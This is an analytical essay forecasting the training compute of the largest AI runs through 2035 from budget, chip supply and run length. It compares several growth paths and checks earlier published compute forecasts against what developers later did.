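The table below uses central values from the earlier steps. Each run starts in January, lasts 8.5 months and achieves 40% utilisation. The largest training system costs $100 billion in 2028 and $300 billion from 2030, adjusted for inflation, while the price of computation falls by a factor of 1.4 each year. World sales of computing power grow by 1.75x a year until 2029 and then by 1.4x a year, as they would if spending on chips stopped growing. One run gets 12% of the world's stock of computing power, which is 80% of a developer's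 15% share.

| Year | Budget limit | Supply limit | Run limit | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2030 | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 2035 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP | 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

The budget is the tightest limit in 2028 and 2035, and in 2030 the budget and chip supply limits are equal. If chip sales kept growing at their recent 2.5x a year until 2029, the supply limit for 2030 would be three times as high, and the budget would be the tightest limit that year too. Very large runs also lose some efficiency, and lowering utilisation to 33% to reflect this reduces the forecasts for 2030 and 2035 to about 2.5 × 10²⁹ and 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

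The result is fast exponential growth in training compute, followed by slower exponential growth. In the fast phase, budgets, run lengths and price-performance all increase. Once the budget reaches its ceiling and runs are as long as developers want, only price-performance keeps improving, so training compute grows by about 1.4x a year.

### Three paths to 2035

A quicker method starts from a known training run and applies a growth rate to each phase. The usual starting point is Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

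In all three paths below, training compute grows by 4x a year at first, the low end of Epoch AI's interval for the recent trend. Path A continues at that rate until 2035. In Path B, the budget stops growing after 2028, so training compute grows by 1.4x a year from price-performance alone. In Path C, the budget keeps rising by about 1.1x a year after 2028, so training compute grows by about 1.55x a year.

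| Year | Path A: 4x throughout | Path B: fixed budget after 2028 | Path C: slowly rising budget after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 5.1 × 10²⁹ | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 7.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 2032 | 8.2 × 10³⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 2035 | 5.2 × 10³² | 3.4 × 10²⁹ | 6.9 × 10²⁹ |

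By 2035, training compute on Path A is about 1,550 times that on Path B. Both paths assume the same hardware progress, so the gap comes entirely from whether developers keep increasing their spending per run after 2028. Paths B and C differ by slightly less than a factor of two, because seven years of growth at 1.1x a year multiplies a budget by about 1.95.

Path A fails the smallest-of-three test. A run of 5 × 10³² FLOP in 2035 would need about 59 billion H100-equivalents. At the prices used above, the system would cost about $96 trillion, close to annual world output. Path A also reaches the latency wall between 2031 and 2034, depending on where the wall is. It is useful only as an extrapolation to compare with the other paths.

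Path B's budgets are conservative. If the run in 2028 lasts 8.5 months, 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP requires a system worth about $60 billion, well below the $100 billion in the first table. A 100-day run would require about $160 billion. This is why Path B ends almost five times lower than the forecast from the three limits, although both grow by 1.4x a year in the slow phase.

The starting point is also uncertain. If the largest training run had grown 4x a year, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, but as of September Epoch AI knew of no run larger than Grok 4's. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing it, since they now publish fewer details about training, or they may have used their new chips for other work. If the largest run in 2026 is no bigger than Grok 4's and growth resumes from there, Path B's forecast for 2035 falls to about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

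### Varying the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption of Path B at a time. The changes in price-performance apply only after 2028, and the changes in share assume that the developer's total compute stays the same.

| Change to Path B | Training compute in 2035 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Budget stops growing after 2027 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Budget stops growing after 2030 | 2.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
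| Price-performance grows by 1.2x a year | 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Price-performance grows by 1.5x a year | 5.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| The run gets half the share of compute | 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| The run gets twice the share of compute | 6.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The forecast depends most on the date when spending reaches its ceiling. Each year of delay replaces a year of 1.4x growth in compute with a year of 4x growth, which multiplies the final amount of compute by about 2.9. A two-year error in the date therefore changes the forecast by a factor of about eight, which is more than it would change across the whole plausible range for price-performance.

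Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) supports this ranking. The study projects the largest run each year from investment, hardware price-performance and run length, much as the budget limit does. It estimates that investment in 2030 is uncertain by a factor of about 300, and hardware and run length by a factor of 3 to 10. The 300 seems high, because the study's own scenarios for the largest cluster range from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of 33, but investment would still be the least certain input at that lower figure.

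The share given to one run is harder to forecast, because it depends on what else a developer could do with the chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, who estimated that when OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. He thought this would be "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. By the end of 2025, the same run would have needed only about 17% of OpenAI's computing power for 100 days at 40% utilisation.

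Developers also have an economic reason not to let the share fall too far. A model with more training can often do the same work with less compute when it is used (inference). Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. Epoch AI estimates that ten times as much training can replace about nine-tenths of the inference. The developer could then get the same results with 10 units of each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. Reported allocations are less balanced, with 60% to 80% of compute going to inference, but both uses remain large.

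Run length can change the result as much as share can. The first table uses a run length of 8.5 months, but Epoch AI mentions reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months. If runs stay that short, the $300 billion system of 2030 would perform only about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a run, unless the developer used the rest of the year to train the same model further.

### How long the slow phase could last

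GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. Path B reaches 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, a 1,600-fold increase in six years. With a fixed budget, the next 1,600-fold increase would take:

ln 1,600 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22 years

Repeating the scaling of 2022 to 2028 would therefore take until about 2050. This is the main argument for expecting a long slowdown if AI does not earn enough to pay for ever larger systems. The argument does not depend on any physical limit, and even assumes that hardware keeps improving at its usual rate.

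Even if competition cut sellers' profit margins enough to halve the price of a complete system, a fixed budget would gain only about two years out of the 22. If the price fell before 2028, the gain would come during the fast phase and make the later slowdown look sharper.

The fixed budget is a weaker assumption, because even without a breakthrough, AI companies would probably get richer as more customers adopted their products. If the budget for the largest run grew by 1.1x a year, training compute would grow by 1.1 × 1.4, or about 1.54x, and the next 1,600-fold increase would arrive around 2045. By then the budget would be about five times as large as in 2028.

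The increase would probably not be smooth. A slowdown could bankrupt companies that borrowed heavily for data centres, and budgets might fall before they recovered. Halving the budget would cancel about two years of progress in price-performance. Such a slump could affect a forecast for 2035 more than the average growth rate over the following decades.

A calculation from the supply side avoids the problem of profit margins, because it leaves out prices:

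training compute = speed per area of chip × area of chips × share used in the run × utilisation × duration

In the fast phase, speed per unit of chip area grows by about 1.35x a year and chip production by 1.65x, close to the rates in Dean's 2025 forecast. The largest run's share of world compute also grows by roughly 1.55x a year. Combined, these raise training compute by about 3.5x a year. In the slow phase, the share stops growing. If production then grows by 1.3x a year and speed per area by 1.2x, training compute grows by 1.56x a year, nearly the same rate as with the slowly rising budget.

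The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because all these later growth rates are judgements. The supply calculation is more useful as a check for contradictions. If the world's compute grows by 1.56x a year while the largest run grows by only 1.4x, the largest run's share of the total falls by about 10% a year. A forecaster who combines a fixed budget with fast growth in chip production should be able to explain why developers would use a shrinking share of the world's chips for their largest runs.

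Epoch AI's 2025 projection also has two phases, with a similar rate in the second. In its middle scenario, investment in the largest training run grows about 3x a year until 2030, then 20% a year because power and chip manufacturing limit further growth. With price-performance growing 1.3x a year, training compute in the second phase grows 1.56x a year if run lengths stay constant.

If price-performance also slowed to 1.2x a year once spending levelled off, a fixed budget would take about 40 years to buy another 1,600-fold increase in training compute.

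### The case for fast growth until 2030

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, makes the case for continued scaling. Epoch AI expects training compute to grow 4x to 5x a year and reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The largest cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to perform that many operations.

Epoch AI first notes that the trend has lasted since 2010 through major changes in how developers build models, including the introduction of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It also argues that companies were already planning and building clusters that would keep the trend going until 2028, and that AI revenue was growing fast enough to pay for larger ones. It found no technical limit that would clearly stop growth before 2030.

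Epoch AI treats investment as the largest uncertainty. Disappointed investors or strict regulation could slow growth, as could shortages of chips or power. A major change in how AI research works could make growth faster or slower than the trend. If AI took over much of the research, for example, progress could be faster than Epoch AI projects.

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports continued growth for the next few years. In November, Epoch AI still said the main trends were likely to continue through 2030. It also found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing by 4x a year and OpenAI's by 3x. These figures cover all of the companies' compute, so single training runs may not be growing as fast, but they show that budgets have not yet levelled off. The reasons to expect an earlier slowdown are the cloud companies' shrinking free cash flow and the argument in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling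 will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

The two sides disagree less about 2030 than you would expect from their growth rates. Epoch AI's headline forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP is much closer to Path B's 6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP than to Path A's 5.1 × 10²⁹. The forecast is 200 times Grok 4's training compute, so growth from Grok 4 would have to average only 2.9x a year. *AI in 2030* also describes 10²⁹ FLOP as 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time, which implies a starting point of 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. The middle scenario in Epoch AI's earlier projection, with a $200 billion cluster, works out at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

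The forecasts disagree mainly about the 2030s. Growth can stay fast only if AI revenue, or investors who expect that revenue soon, can pay for systems costing trillions of dollars. Otherwise, a reasonable central forecast for 2035 is about 10³⁰ FLOP, between Path C and the forecast from the three limits. A plausible range is 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The low end corresponds to an early ceiling or slow hardware progress, and the high end to fast growth until 2030 followed by growth of 1.55x a year.

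The change between phases will probably be more gradual than in the table of paths. Suppose growth is 4x a year until 2027, then 3x, 2.5x, 2x and 1.7x in the next four years, and 1.55x after that. Training compute would reach about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2035, higher than in Path C even though growth begins to slow a year earlier. A fall in growth from 4x to 3x therefore does not necessarily mean that the slow phase has fully arrived.

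### Common errors

It is easy to count a gain twice when combining the steps. The growth of 4x a year in the fast phase already includes better price-performance. Multiplying it by 1.4x for hardware gives 5.6x a year and makes the forecast 29 times too high after ten years. Mixing the two ways of splitting growth also counts a gain twice, for instance when a forecaster multiplies budget growth by growth in chip production. The larger budget buys the additional chips, so both factors count the same increase.

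Another error is to treat a one-time gain as a permanent growth rate. Extending a run from 100 days to 8.5 months multiplies its compute by 2.6. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but developers will soon use up this source. The largest run's share of world compute cannot keep growing either. If it rose to 26% in 2030 and kept growing by 1.55x a year, it would reach 150% in 2034.

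The chip supply has also had one-time gains. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the industry was already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games. Companies could switch existing factories to AI chips much faster than they could build new ones. Once AI uses most of the capacity that can be switched, further growth depends on new construction. A growth rate measured during the switch will therefore be too high for a forecast of the following decade.

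As long as the largest training run uses only a few per cent of the world's AI capacity, it can grow faster than that capacity does. Forecasters sometimes overlook this and apply a limit on the whole industry to a single run.

The opposite mistake is to forget that other runs also need chips and power. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, all notable training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one. Its most aggressive scenario has a $1 trillion cluster for the largest run in 2030, but more than 50 other models are close behind, and the hardware for all of them costs up to $13 trillion. Training alone would need about 700 GW of power, while Epoch AI expected worldwide capacity for all AI to be around 100 GW. An earlier version needed even more, so Epoch AI had already cut the aggressive budget from $2 trillion to $1 trillion and the middle one from $300 billion to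 $200 billion.

Even at 1.4x a year, training compute grows about tenfold in seven years, and the run at the end of Path B uses about 670 times as much compute as Grok 4's. Better training methods would also keep increasing what developers can achieve with each operation. Estimates that Epoch AI cites put this improvement at between 1.8x and 5.3x a year. The improvement might slow too, since researchers need compute to test new methods, but a fixed budget for the largest run would not by itself stop AI from improving.

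## Testing the method on earlier forecasts

The oldest published forecasts of training compute are now eight years old, old enough to compare with what developers did. They were wrong by factors of hundreds or thousands. Later forecasts seem better, though developers now publish so little about training that some are impossible to score.

### The 2018 trend

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than 10x a year. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself to play Go.

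Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could last "several more years", but they did not name a figure for any future year. They expected start-ups to make cheaper AI chips and researchers to keep finding ways to use more chips at once. They also thought budgets could grow a lot, because the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. According to Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years with existing technology.

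The trend had almost ended. Compared with AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 in 2020 took only about twice as much compute, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 125 times as much. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500,000-fold by then.

The trend's apparent error depends on where the extrapolation starts. AlphaGo Zero was far above the line that OpenAI fitted through all its data. Lohn and Musser (2022) extended that line to the date of GPT-3's release and got about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero instead gives a figure more than 50 times as high. The growth rate also changed as more data came in. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, which followed up on these early forecasts, uses a doubling time of six months. The table extends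 both rates to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Forecast for July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 3.4 months | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 55,000 times too high |
| OpenAI's fitted line, June 2020 | 3.4 months | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 900 times too high |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 6 months | 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 15 times too high |
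| GPT-3, June 2020 | 6 months | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 30% too low |

The close match in the last row is partly luck, because GPT-3 is a favorable starting point. But the slower rate gives much more accurate forecasts from either starting point.

Training compute grew fast before 2018 largely because developers moved from a few GPUs to large clusters, a change that could happen only once. AlexNet's developers used two gaming GPUs for less than a week. According to OpenAI, most researchers before 2014 used one to eight GPUs because few had the infrastructure for more, and the largest projects then used between 10 and 100. Bigger batches and better connections between chips later made much larger clusters worthwhile. A large company could easily afford to go from two gaming cards to several million dollars' worth of hardware, but another increase by the same factor would have cost billions.

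Extending a slow trend can be just as misleading. Between 1959 and 2012, training compute doubled about every two years. A forecaster who extended that rate from AlexNet would have predicted about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by mid-2025, which is too low by a factor of more than ten million.

### How long money could sustain it

In July 2018, Carey asked how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records that this figure appeared in the first version of OpenAI's post. He assumed that computation would become ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, which means a dollar would buy 21% to 78% more each year. The rate since then has been about 40%, well within that range.

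He started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including experiments before the final run. He capped a private company's budget at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. He capped the US government's at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, based on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. At these rates, a company could sustain the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6. If specialised chips made computation another thousand times cheaper, both could continue for three or four more years.

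Carey's calculation has a small error. To find how fast costs rise, he subtracted the yearly fall in prices from the number of *years per* tenfold increase in compute, instead of from the number of tenfold increases *per year*. Correcting this moves his dates earlier by up to about half a year, which does not affect his conclusion.

Carey described his dates as upper limits and warned that the trend might stop sooner. It stopped long before companies ran out of money. The hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development was about $90 million, only nine times his figure for AlphaGo Zero, whereas his ceiling for private spending was 2,000 times that figure. He estimated well what developers could afford, but this was a poor guide to what they would spend because they had no good reason to raise spending tenfold every year.

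### Lohn and Musser's three limits

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser tested the same trend against cost, chip supply and the difficulty of training on many chips at once. They priced computation at Google's rental rate for its TPUs, about $450 for 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the trend continued, the largest run would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if computation per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP by May 2027. The trend would also require every GPU in every data centre for three years to complete a single run by the end of 2025.

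They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have done so. They were right, since GPT-3 was already well below the trend line and no later model reached it.

Several of their inputs were less accurate:

- **Price.** They found that Nvidia's A100 offered only 5% more speed per dollar than the older V100. That comparison used 32-bit arithmetic, although they also noted that shorter number formats had made training two to three times faster.
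- **Chip supply.** They estimated that 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year, partly by assuming that data centres' 37% share of Nvidia's revenue was also their share of its chips. If all 35 million were A100s, they would equal about 12 million H100s. Dean later put production in 2023 at only 2 million H100-equivalents.
- **Engineering.** They called communication between chips arguably the main obstacle and cited experts who doubted that developers could use many more chips in parallel. The Megatron-Turing model of 2021 had used 4,480 GPUs. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000, according to leaked data that Transformer reports.

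None of these errors changed the conclusion, because the trend was so steep. Lohn and Musser calculated that even ten times as many chips would postpone the shortage by only a year.

They also estimated that GPT-4 would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it had 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3. That is about twice the later estimate for the real model. Their cost estimate of $200 million was five times too high, partly because they overestimated the compute and partly because they used rental prices.

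Their broader conclusion has held up less well. They expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on large increases in compute, but the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. The earlier trend could not continue, but the one that replaced it was also fast, at 4x to 5x a year.

### The missing gigawatt sites

In 2024, an argument circulated online that scaling would slow immediately after GPT-5. GPT-4 had probably needed 15 to 25 megawatts, and a model trained on ten times as many chips would need about 250. The next tenfold step would take 2.5 gigawatts, but the largest data centres drew only about 150 megawatts. If a 2.5-gigawatt site took four years to build, the number of chips in a run could grow by only about 1.8x a year. The prediction was made with only about one-in-three confidence, and critics soon pointed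 out that developers could spread a run over several sites.

OpenAI had to do something like that even before GPT-5. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that OpenAI "had to go to multicluster training" because no single cluster had enough compute. He did not say how far apart the clusters were, so this is only limited evidence about training across distant sites.

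The largest single site in Epoch AI's data has also grown quickly, from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 1.5 million at Colossus 2. That site has only about 1 gigawatt of power, so the argument was right that a 2.5-gigawatt site would take years. But it treated chips as interchangeable. If the 2.5 million chips in its second step were A100s, like GPT-4's, they would be as fast as about 830,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has nearly twice that computing speed with less than half the power.

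GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, and a year later no known training run was larger than Grok 4's. Any slowdown needs a different explanation from the one in the argument, although a forecaster who looked only at published runs might still think the argument had come true.

### Why GPT-5 fell below the trend

Each earlier generation of GPT models took about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Growth of 5x a year from GPT-4 would have brought GPT-5 to about 10²⁷ FLOP, but according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The exact amounts are unknown.

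The main reason was that developers found a better use for the compute. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training is everything after it, including reinforcement learning. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In late 2024 they learned to train reasoning models, and scaling up post-training then helped at least as much as scaling up pre-training by the same factor. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the new methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million.

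OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it would have needed training tasks it did not yet have and many more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on larger models. It was also under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models were ahead at programming and the public had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

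Chips were scarce at the time too, since a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that building a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold every year, which he considered unrealistic. He thought that building one every three years might be feasible.

Yet OpenAI's resources were growing fast while its flagship run shrank. Its spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and its total computing power more than quadrupled over 2025. The run shrank because it received a smaller share of that computing power. Suppose a developer's computing power quadruples while the share it gives to its largest run falls from 10% to 1%. If the run's length and utilisation stay the same, its training compute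 falls by 60%, even though the developer is nowhere near a limit on money, chips or electricity.

Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast, also told Transformer that the choice was an economic trade-off between pre-training, post-training and running the finished model. The example of Grok 4 supports that view. xAI used more compute for it than anyone is known to have used for a model before, but the article reports that it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

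A second explanation is that very large runs no longer justify their cost, which would effectively cap training compute. GPT-5 alone cannot rule that out. Epoch AI argued that the pause would be temporary because post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months. At that point, tripling post-training compute would double the cost of the whole run, so gains from post-training would no longer come at little extra cost. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it acknowledged that shortages of good data or training tasks might be harder to overcome than it thought.

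Public information isn't enough to check that prediction. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranking of overall capabilities, but the largest known training run was still Grok 4's. Either GPT-6 Astra used less compute than Grok 4, or nobody outside OpenAI knows enough to estimate how much it used.

### What to measure when developers stop publishing

When OpenAI compiled its 2018 data, developers often described their models and hardware in enough detail to count the operations. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two to three and confirmed most of them with the people who had trained the models. Epoch AI now has limited data on closed frontier models released since early 2025.

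Epoch AI bases its estimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute, for example, on comments from Anthropic that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which it converts to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". With estimates this uncertain, it takes several years of data to distinguish growth of 3x a year from growth of 5x.

Three kinds of evidence remain, and each measures something other than a training run.

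Chip sales can be used to estimate how much computing power exists. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of revenue from computing products in its 2025 fiscal year. If all of it had come from H100s at $30,000 each, Nvidia would have sold 3.4 million chips. The actual method divides the revenue among chip types and uses a price for each. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the resulting 90% intervals span about a factor of two. They are narrowest for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon, which discloses less.

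Site power shows how much compute a developer can use. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity for each year since the end of 2023, when it was 0.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how to divide the capacity added each year among the chips Nvidia was selling at the time, using the power each chip needs once it is in a server. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports the resulting growth, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.7 million (range 1.3 to 2.2 million) in two years.

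Compute bills provide a separate check. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would rent about 910,000 H100-equivalents for the whole year. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during the year, the average was about 900,000. Neither estimate is precise enough to expect such close agreement. For example, an hourly price of $1.70 or $2.35 would change the first by about 15%.

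None of these substitutes shows how much compute went into the largest run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research, which includes experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments took most of the company's compute in 2024. At 40% utilisation, all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. A 100-day run on 5% of those chips would use less compute than Grok 4's training run, and a run on half of them would use six times as much as Grok 4's. The substitutes are therefore better for testing forecasts of budgets and supply than forecasts of individual runs.

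### The AI 2027 forecast so far

The compute forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, is easier to score because it concerns the world's stock of chips. In April 2025, Dean projected that this stock would grow 2.25x a year, reaching 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

The first of those forecasts, 18 million, was close to the actual number, about 20 million. Dean overestimated the existing stock and underestimated growth, and the two errors partly cancelled. He started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI's finding that the stock tripled in 2025 implies a start nearer 7 million. The difference between 18 and 20 million is smaller than the uncertainty in the sales data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* initially gave the world total as "more than 15 million",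 which could have made the same forecast look slightly high.

His forecast for the leading developer was also close. He estimated that OpenAI had about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and projected growth of 3.4x a year for whichever company led. That gives about 1.6 million at the end of 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million.

Dean's next two forecasts look too low. Manufacturers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If sales kept growing at the recent 2.5x a year, manufacturers would sell about 33 million more in 2026, bringing the total to around 53 million, a third more than Dean expected. His forecast of 100 million by the end of 2027 would then be right only if sales growth slowed to about 1.5x. Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

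The error probably came from underestimating spending. Dean expected spending on AI data centres to reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but the annual rate was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Spending has exceeded his forecast by more than the number of chips has, so each dollar probably bought fewer chips than he assumed.

### Errors that recur

Forecasters have repeatedly extended a growth rate from the steepest part of the record. OpenAI's trend was the extreme case, but the same error was possible with chip sales. Epoch AI reports that new computing capacity grew about 6x in 2023, during the first wave of demand after ChatGPT, and about 2.5x a year afterwards. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate for two years would have been almost six times too high.

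Ceilings tend to be too low because forecasters base them on the largest budgets or data centres that exist at the time. Carey's private ceiling matched the research budgets of 2017, and the gigawatt argument started from the data centres of 2024. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that leading developers are planning systems that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Cotra's 2020 spending path had a generous cap but grew towards it too slowly.

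How much a misplaced ceiling matters depends on the growth rate. If a ceiling is really *k* times as high as the forecaster thinks and compute grows by a factor *g* a year, the limit arrives later by:

delay in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

A tenfold error means a delay of 11 months on OpenAI's 2018 trend, 20 months at growth of 4x a year, and almost seven years at 1.4x a year. Lohn and Musser could therefore estimate the number of chips roughly and still get the date nearly right. A forecaster today has much less room for error and needs to estimate the ceiling more carefully.
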